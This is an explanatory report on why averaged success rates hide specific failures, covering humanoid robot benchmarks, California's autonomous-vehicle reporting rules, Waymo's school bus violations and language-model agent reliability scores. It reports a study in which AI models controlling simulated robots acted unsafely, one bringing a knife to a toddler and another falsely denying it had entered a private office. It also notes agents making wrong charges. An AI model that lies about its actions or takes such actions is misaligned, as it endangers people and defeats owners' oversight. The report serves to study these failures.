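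That overall finding doesn't guarantee an improvement on every task. So readers can check this, the researchers published the outcomes of individual trials, as well as results and statistical comparisons for each task. They recorded both complete successes and the share of milestones reached. A company that wants a robot for one job can therefore look up a similar task instead of relying on the overall result.

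A pooled total gives much less information than results for each task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored trials. The 39 failures could include every trial of up to three tasks, or they could be spread across all ten tasks, with at least one success on each.

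Robots do better when the job is narrow. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported success rates above 99% for warehouse picking. In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Warehouse and factory operators can control which objects a robot handles and where they are, so the robot faces fewer unfamiliar situations than it would in a home.

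The 96% figure doesn't show whether the robot occasionally drops parts of every type or always fails on one type that makes up 4% of the parts. In the second case, the factory would need a person or another machine to handle that type, so a buyer should ask for results for each part type.

### Which failures could hurt people?

For most of the tasks that the BEHAVIOR robots never completed, such as polishing shoes or making a pizza, failure would leave work undone but wouldn't endanger anyone. Many of the individual mistakes wouldn't endanger anyone either. In 2025, Larchenko and colleagues labeled the causes of failure on 15 of the 50 tasks and found that about a third of the failures came from clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects.

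Some of the other failures would be more serious outside a simulation. The robot sometimes fell backwards while squatting to pick something up from the floor, which could injure someone standing behind a real robot. In other trials, it made such a mess that it could no longer complete the task. The contest's score doesn't separate these failures from harmless ones. A robot that falls over and one that stops moving get the same score if they have met the same number of goal conditions.

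An unfinished job can also be dangerous if someone assumes it is done. A homeowner who believes the robot has installed the smoke detectors may sleep in a house without a working alarm. Someone needs to check the result every time when a robot succeeds in only two of 30 trials.

The clearest evidence of dangerous behavior comes from tests designed to provoke it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved safely and honestly when the scenarios were written descriptions, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

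In 62 of 100 simulations, another model, Claude Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. False reports make other failures harder to catch, because the owner may rely on the robot's account. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these percentages are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in ordinary homes.

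Neither failure happened every time. Haiku brought the toddler a knife in 30 of the 100 simulations, so someone who watched only a few trials could easily have missed this and concluded that Haiku was safe.

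## Why did California stop counting disengagements?

The robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge attempted a fixed list of tasks, so anyone with the detailed results could look up which ones they always failed. Self-driving cars have no such list, because they encounter whatever is on the road. In California, the press and campaigners often judged these cars by their average number of miles per *disengagement*, meaning a switch from automated driving to the test driver because of a technology failure or a safety concern. Car developers persuaded the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that disengagements were a poor measure of safety, and it ended the reports behind that figure in April 2026. The new reports separate several kinds of failure, but they still don't show how often a car handles a given situation successfully.

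### What companies had to report

From 2014, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves and when the self-driving technology had disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition. A disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure, or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, it counted if safety required switching the technology off.

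The old rule, section 227.50 in title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, required the filings to include totals as well as the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what had ended the automated driving, and a plain-language explanation of the cause.

Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives one number per company, and a higher number looks better, so the results are easy to read as a ranking. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the final year's filings this way in its release *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. In the same release, the group criticized a ballot measure from Uber, which plans to use Nuro's technology in its robotaxis.

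| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The headline presents an average as a limit. A car that averages 646 miles between disengagements will sometimes go much more than 700 miles without one, and sometimes much less.

The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which covers December 2024 to November 2025, notes that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. An article on an earlier year's filings, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, called them the public's best glimpse of road testing but warned that companies had a lot of leeway in what they reported. Hawkins wrote in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving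 car reports* that the filings were a reminder of how few measures of success the public had.

The table probably also leaves out almost half of the testing. Its three companies drove 4.7 million miles, while the state's total was more than 9 million. According to the California State Assembly, 4.19 million of the state's miles were driverless, which is close to the difference between the two totals. A year earlier, only 12% of a much smaller total was driverless, based on the figures in CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). A ratio based on test drivers taking over was therefore becoming less relevant to the testing that companies did.

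### What the ratio hides

Suppose a company tests its cars for 100,000 miles. The cars encounter a police officer directing traffic by hand 20 times, and the test driver has to take over every time. Other problems cause 30 more disengagements, so the company averages 2,000 miles per disengagement. If it adds another 100,000 miles on quiet freeways, with only two more disengagements, its average rises to about 3,850 miles, even though the cars still fail every time they encounter an officer directing traffic.

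The company could also improve its average by avoiding the streets where officers direct traffic. Without those 20 disengagements, the first 100,000 miles would average about 3,330 miles per disengagement. Either change raises the average without improving how the cars drive.

Real failures seem to depend on the type of street. In a 2023 letter quoted by the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transportation authority said that the incidents reported by the public were concentrated on downtown streets, intersections and streets with public transport or bicycle routes. People are more likely to notice a stalled car on a busy street, so the true pattern may be weaker. But a company that tests mainly on such streets would probably get a worse ratio than one that avoids them.

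The count also depended on judgment. For a takeover to count, safety had to "require" it, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether it did. If a driver took the wheel because a cyclist was wobbling ahead, one company might report a disengagement, while another might decide the car would have avoided the cyclist and report nothing.

Cautious test drivers make the same software look worse. Suppose a car meets ten awkward situations in 10,000 miles. A driver who takes over in all ten averages 1,000 miles per disengagement, while one who waits to see what the car does and takes over only twice averages 5,000. A company could therefore improve its ratio by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.

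The ratio also doesn't measure severity. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that small rounding errors had shut down its driving system and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Under the old definition, a shutdown like that counts as one disengagement, and so does a reported takeover that only prevents a missed turn on an empty road.

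The reports left out commercial driverless service, because companies had to report disengagements for vehicles with a testing permit but not for those with the deployment permit needed to charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers. Waymo's latest entry in the table covers 3.3 million miles.

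As a result, the state received no regular reports of some of the most disruptive failures. In August 2023, days after another state agency let the robotaxi company Cruise expand its service, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. The DMV generally learned about stranded vehicles from social media and the news.

### Did Nuro's cars get worse?

Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. According to totals that Consumer Watchdog took from the state's data, Nuro drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024 and 157,561 miles with 244 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025. The increase is much too large to be luck.

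A change in the mix of roads could account for the whole drop, even if Nuro's cars drove equally well in both years. Suppose, using invented rates, that in both years the cars disengaged once every 300 miles on difficult streets and once every 10,000 miles on easy ones. If difficult streets made up 12% of the driving in the first year and 45% in the second, the average distance between disengagements would fall from about 2,050 miles to about 640.

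Nuro had a reason to change its testing. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* notes that the company had earlier received a state permit for driverless deliveries with a small robot vehicle. In July 2025, Nuro announced its robotaxi partnership with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Preparing to carry passengers could have led it to test on harder routes or report takeovers more strictly.

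The new robotaxi is a less likely explanation. Electrek (2026) reports that its production-intent version was only starting road tests in January 2026, after the reporting year had ended on November 30. Nuro could still have tested new software for the robotaxi in other cars before November 30.

The totals don't show whether the roads, the reporting or the cars changed. Sorting Nuro's 244 disengagements by cause and location would narrow the possibilities. For example, a jump in disengagements at construction sites could mean that the cars got worse at handling those sites or that they drove past more of them. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how many sites the cars passed each year.

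### What the filings showed about causes

Researchers have studied the filings in more detail than the ratio provides. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) examined trends in disengagements, their triggers and the limitations of the regulations. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) includes disengagement data in a broader analysis of how automated vehicles can fail.

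*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) sorted 39,273 disengagements from 2018 to 2022 into six classes.

| Class | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 15,155 | 38.6% |
| Planning | 6,822 | 17.4% |
| Environment and other road users | 6,352 | 16.2% |
| Control | 6,262 | 15.9% |
| Perception | 3,804 | 9.7% |
| Hardware and software | 878 | 2.2% |

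Perception means detecting what is around the car, planning means deciding what the car should do, and control means carrying that out. These distinctions help engineers because a car that doesn't detect a cyclist needs a different fix from one that detects the cyclist but plans a bad route. But the largest class of disengagements describes what the test driver did, and its name doesn't indicate what went wrong.

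Test drivers started 77% of the disengagements and the automated system started the rest, so most of the count depended on the drivers' judgment about when to step in.

About 82% of the disengagements happened on streets and 18% on highways. Kohanpour and colleagues don't give the mileage for each type of road, so these shares don't show which was harder for the cars. If 95% of the miles were on streets, the disengagement rate on highways was about four times the rate on streets. If only half were on streets, the rate on streets was more than four times the rate on highways.

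The pooled results also depend heavily on which companies were testing. Waymo accounted for under 3% of the disengagements, while Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz together accounted for 61%. The table of causes therefore mainly describes problems in those three companies' test cars, and may be a poor guide to robotaxis.

### Why the DMV dropped the count

The California DMV first planned to keep disengagement reports. Its draft regulations of April 2025 included a section on them, which it removed after the public comments. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports. Companies argued that disengagements no longer measured safety well, and said they relied on more direct comparisons with human drivers. They also pointed out that test drivers often take over for routine reasons.

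The California DMV accepts that argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the old definition covered only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were also reporting routine takeovers, the DMV could have enforced the definition or made it clearer. Legislators had also considered improving the reports by adding the exact coordinates of each disengagement, as proposed in a bill published by LegiScan.

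The industry was right that the ratio was misleading, but readers calculated that ratio themselves. The rule required the reports to give a cause and a type of road for each disengagement, so ending them removed that information along with the bad headlines. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what replaced the reports.

### What companies report now

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, the day the California DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace the single count with separate reports. The table combines the adopted text with the DMV's instructions to companies, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

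| Report | What triggers it | Useful details | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance stops the system from driving reliably | Cause, time and coordinates | Testing with a driver, and some deployed vehicles |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person must drive or retrieve it | Minutes stopped, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was on rail tracks | Driverless testing and deployment |
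| Hard braking | The vehicle brakes harder than a set threshold | Type of object, its distance and the closing speed | Testing only |
| Miles traveled | Regular filing | Miles driven in automated mode | Testing and deployment |
| Collision | A crash that federal rules require companies to report | The full federal report | Testing and deployment |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | The alleged violation, time and place | Testing and deployment, from July 1, 2026 |

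Companies must report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. This prevents them from using the simulation to decide afterwards that a takeover didn't matter.

Braking counts as hard when the vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), its deceleration exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, and the posted speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher. The DMV changed an earlier version of this threshold because it could have counted harmless or even sensible braking and misled the public about safety.

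These reports make some types of failure much easier to see. A company must record what its system identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". A cluster of those entries would suggest that the cars were braking for things that weren't there. Sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions, and federal regulators investigated Cruise over that problem in 2023. They closed the case the next year, after a software recall.

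The immobilization reports should also help identify failures that affect many cars at once. They show whether several vehicles from the same company were stuck within 50 meters of each other, and they cover commercial service, which the disengagement reports did not.

### What the new reports still miss

A car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then drives away by itself may not count as immobilized, since nobody had to drive or retrieve it. During a large power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the road because the traffic signals had gone dark, but the California State Assembly notes that they eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot.

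The braking reports leave out roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. But when it limited where driverless trucks may go, it described these slower roads as including complex places such as residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores. Companies also do not have to explain what led to each braking event, because the DMV dropped that requirement from its draft after they objected to the work involved.

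A car that fails to brake when it should doesn't generate a braking report. The Honda that didn't slow down for a dummy in reflective strips would not have appeared in such data unless it hit someone. Similarly, a driverless car that regularly passes stopped school buses may be working as its designers intended, without malfunctioning, braking hard or needing rescue. Unless it crashes, this behavior would appear in the state's regular reports only if a police officer saw a violation and issued a notice.

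Most importantly, the new reports omit the number of encounters. In the invented example, the 20 disengagements involving police officers could have come from 20 encounters, a 0% success rate, or from 2,000, a 99% success rate. The reports give the failures and the total miles for each type of permit, so readers can't tell which rate is correct.

The coordinates of each failure offer a partial remedy. An analyst could see, for example, that failures cluster around one railroad crossing and ask the company how often its cars use it. The DMV can also demand details of every incident of a particular type. To calculate a success rate, though, the DMV would also have to ask for the crossings completed without incident, which none of the regular reports includes.

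Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. As of early December, the DMV did not appear to have published any of this data, so outsiders could not yet check whether it shows failures that the old ratio hid.

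## Can a fleet have few crashes and still mishandle school buses?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do over the same distance, yet they have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The crash record doesn't reflect this, because none of the known school bus incidents ended in a collision.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury (about 180 instead of about 1,020).

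Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage data from the areas where its cars operate to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of those are never reported to the police. They don't adjust the rate for serious injuries, so that comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

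The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The researchers can't adjust for the time of day, and the cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it helped cause them, because police data wouldn't list a vehicle in that position either. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it relied on crash reports that federal rules require, used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3 crashes and 58.

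The gains are uneven, though. The table shows injury crashes for six of the crash types that Waymo reports.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

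Front-to-rear collisions would make up about a sixth of the human drivers' injury crashes, but they make up almost half of Waymo's. The table counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to stop another driver from rear-ending it, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars follow too closely or brake badly.

### The school bus incidents

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17.

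NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the bus from a side street and stopped, but then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search the video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymos. In November the district sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove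 on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). By January there were at least 22 videos, seven of which showed children, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A new version, which reached most of the cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. With this version, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that it was blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses.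 The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

Five of the 19 violations recorded by the district happened after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about its software. Some cars did not get the fix until November 17, so those five violations alone don't prove that it had failed. In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot so that Waymo could test its software for four hours. The district still recorded two or three more violations afterward, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the total was 24.

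The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On November 24, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall didn't change how the cars drove, because all of them already had the November update.

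On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. The Austin district knew of 16 violations by November 18, 2025, and reported only a handful over the next two months. So NHTSA either knows of many incidents that are not public or has left some of the early ones out of its count.

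Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports that claim. The claim is consistent with NHTSA's account if the later incidents happened between mid-November and March.

If the claim is correct, it is good evidence of improvement. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, the Austin district would have recorded about 15 in the first ten weeks of the new school year. However, a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but the safety engineer Phil Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta have depended on people happening to see the cars.

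### The car that asked for help

One of the incidents after the fix involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars going in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car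 behind it did the same.

This was a failure of the *hand-off*, the point at which the system passes a task or decision to a person. In the incidents behind the recall, cars moved when they should have waited, whereas this car waited and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The incident should count as a failure of the service, even if a tester who looked only at the software might give it some credit for stopping and asking. A mistake by the remote staff can endanger a child at the roadside just as a mistake by the software can.

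The case also shows that relying on people to cover a system's weak spots reduces risk only if they are more reliable than the system in those situations and have the information they need to decide. The drivers who passed the bus made the wrong decision even though they were at the scene.

### Why the crash record could not show this

Waymo told NHTSA that the behavior behind the recall had caused no collisions, and the NTSB found none on January 12. In a crash rate, a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone counts the same as one that waits, because both add miles and no crashes.

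If a Waymo had injured a child while passing a school bus, the fleet's pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from 7 to 8, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The reduction would have fallen only from 93% to about 91%. Sorting the crashes into finer categories would not reveal the problem before such a crash happened, because there would be no school bus crashes to count.

The record also combines different versions of the software. Large numbers of cars ran the faulty version for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total through June 2026. Koopman argues that if the failures were new in the fall of 2025, Waymo's earlier miles did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo traces the behavior to one release, which supports this argument.

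On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NHTSA (2026) lists one injury and is investigating. The collision belongs in the count of injury crashes whether or not it shows a fault in the car's driving, but that count leaves out the cars that drove past school buses as children got on or off.

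### How often do the cars get it right?

The cars evidently handle school buses correctly some of the time, so the known incidents show a repeated failure rather than a task the system always fails. CBS News reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told the Senate in February 2026 that the cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters every single week". Education Week (2026) quotes a similar statement from January.

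But Waymo has not published how often its cars met a stopped bus with its lights flashing and waited correctly. An "encounter" could include driving past a bus that is moving normally, which doesn't test whether the car stops when it should. Suppose there are 2,000 encounters a week and Austin has 8% of them, matching its share of Waymo's miles. Austin would then have 160 encounters a week, and 1.5 violations a week would mean a failure rate of about 1%. If only one encounter in ten involved flashing lights, the rate would be about 9%.

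Waymo probably has a better figure, because its engineers noticed that the rate of illegal passes was rising. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo's report to NHTSA gives neither rate.

The cars may have come closer to failing every time in a narrower category of stops. Waymo says the problem arose when a car decided that it was blocking the bus. If the cars drove on every time they decided this, they failed at all of those stops. An outside tester could not have set up this category in advance, because it is defined by a decision inside the software. Waymo found it by studying the failures.

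Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's district records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed cameras. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million violations. The few dozen known Waymo violations are a tiny part of the problem, but there are also very few Waymos.

An opinion column in School Transportation News counts one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin and one for every four Waymos, a rate about 65 times as high. But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. Based on NHTSA's October 2025 figures of about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, a Waymo covers about 1,000 miles a week. If a private car covers 12,000 miles a year, the Waymos' rate per mile is about 15 times as high. Many vehicles in greater Austin rarely drive near the district's buses, and allowing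 for that would shrink the gap further.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymos were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Nobody can calculate the ratio properly without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. The evidence suggests that Waymos did worse than people for at least part of the 2025–26 school year, but it doesn't show how they compare now.

### Is a good average enough?

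When Waymo announced the recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This persuades people who judge a fleet by the total harm it prevents. If 271.3 million miles of driving avoided about 840 injury crashes, delaying the service until it handles every situation well would leave more people hurt. Waymo makes the same argument, citing a study by the research organization RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

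Others outside Waymo agree. Adie Tomer, who studies transport at the Brookings Institution, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that self-driving vehicles already have a much lower fatality rate. That claim goes further than Waymo's data, which can't yet support a separate comparison of deaths. A reader who commented on Koopman's article was more cautious, supporting the investigation but asking whether being less safe in a few rare situations might be worth it if the cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall.

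Koopman thinks a known danger to children needs its own response, however well the system performs on average. He argues that a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably lose their license, while Waymo kept operating as its fixes failed. His earlier article, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, frames the issue in terms of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. A robotaxi is supposed to work safely within those conditions, so a company whose cars can't handle stopped school buses could exclude the times and places where they are likely to meet one.

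A rough calculation shows how the district's request might have affected safety. Austin had about 100 Waymos, which at 1,000 miles a week each would drive 100,000 miles a week. The hours the district named make up about a quarter of the week, so a ten-week pause would have removed about 250,000 miles of driving. If average human drivers had covered those miles instead, there would have been about 0.7 more injury crashes, including about 0.04 serious ones, based on Waymo's figures for Austin. The pause would have prevented about 15 illegal passes.

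On these assumptions, pausing service during school hours would reduce serious injuries only if more than about one illegal pass in 350 seriously injured someone. At that rate, the 39.3 million illegal passes in the national survey would have caused more than 100,000 serious injuries, so the real rate is surely much lower. If the only alternative was for average human drivers to make every trip instead, the people who judge by total harm have the better argument, even about the pause.

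But Waymo had other choices. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either might have reduced the illegal passes while keeping most of the safety benefit. The fleet's overall record is a strong argument for letting it operate, but gives Waymo little reason to refuse an inexpensive precaution against a specific failure. It is hard to say how much these precautions would have cost, since Waymo has not published an estimate.

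Koopman also worries that if Waymo's checks before release missed this problem, they may have missed others, some of which may come to light only as the service expands. Later events support that concern. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the freeway problem. The hand-signal problem resembles the school bus failures, in which a car stopped as it should and then moved off too soon.

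Waymo has restricted its service in at least one case. When it recalled its software because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, it limited freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. A mistake at freeway speed may well be more dangerous than passing a school bus, and using surface streets instead may cost the company less than suspending service during the morning and afternoon rush. Either would be a reason to treat the two cases differently. The overall crash record was the same in both cases, so it can't justify the difference.

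## What do average scores hide about language-model agents?

Testers can study language-model agents more closely than robotaxis, because they can reset a simulated database and give an agent the same task again. In two large benchmarks from 2026, 31% and 68% of the tasks were failed by every model tested. Many of those tasks are long or involve several services, and agents that fail them seem mostly to leave work unfinished. Errors that cost people money, such as a wrong charge or a false confirmation, are harder to predict, because they also occur in the kinds of tasks agents usually complete.

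### How reliability differs from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and GAIA, a set of problems for general-purpose assistants. They calculated twelve measures of reliability designed to be independent of how many tasks an agent completes. The measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm.

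One of them, outcome consistency, asks whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If a share p of the trials succeed, the task's score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task it completes in half its trials scores 0, and one it completes in four out of five scores 0.36. The original formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results. The researchers corrected it after four people pointed out the mistake, and the new version appears on their online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

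A task that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1, the same as a task that always succeeds. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but it means an agent can score high by failing many tasks every time. On the dashboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69. Most of the weaker agent's consistency must come from tasks it usually fails.

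Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over 18 months of model releases. The dashboard has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. None of the four is a current flagship, so the newest models may do better.

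The accuracy and reliability scales are also hard to compare, because reliability has less room to rise. The agent that completes 16.7% of its tasks still has an overall reliability score of 0.69 out of 1, and the most reliable agent has 0.87.

Two of the twelve measures concern safety. Compliance reflects how rarely an agent breaks a rule, and harm severity reflects how serious its violations are. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For most of the 15 agents on the dashboard, the combined safety score is close to what this formula gives:

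safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − severity score)

The term subtracted from 1 is the expected harm, which is the chance of a violation multiplied by its average seriousness. One agent scores 0.94 for compliance and 0.47 for severity, so its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.97. This is higher than either of the other two scores, even though the agent's violations are fairly serious. The newest models break fewer rules overall. The most common violations on the dashboard are incorrect charges and refunds, so an agent with a safety score of 0.97 may still charge some customers twice.

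If an agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, it could pass them to a person. To test this, Princeton University measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54. An agent can score poorly on this test even if its confidence is right on average. For example, if an agent is 80% confident about every task and completes 80% of them, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

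While checking whether agents could cheat on GAIA, the researchers also found that the agent had failed every task with an Excel file because their own software was missing a component. Such failures look like any others until someone sorts them by file type.

### Where the failures fall

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in customer-service software, covering nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. A trial passes only if it meets every requirement of the task. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%.

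Banerjee and colleagues gave each failed trial one main cause. The table shows how many of the 555 trials failed for each of the most common causes, from the least affected system to the most affected.

| Main cause of failure | Failed trials per system |
|---|---|
| The agent did not carry out a required action | 54 to 157 |
| The reply did not tell the customer what it should have | 14 to 34 |
| The agent used the wrong details, such as the wrong account | 5 to 14 |
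| The agent did something the task prohibited | 4 to 15 |

Missing actions were the most common cause of failure for every system. The method somewhat overstates their share because it checks for missing actions first. A trial in which the agent skipped a required step and also broke a rule counts only as a missing action.

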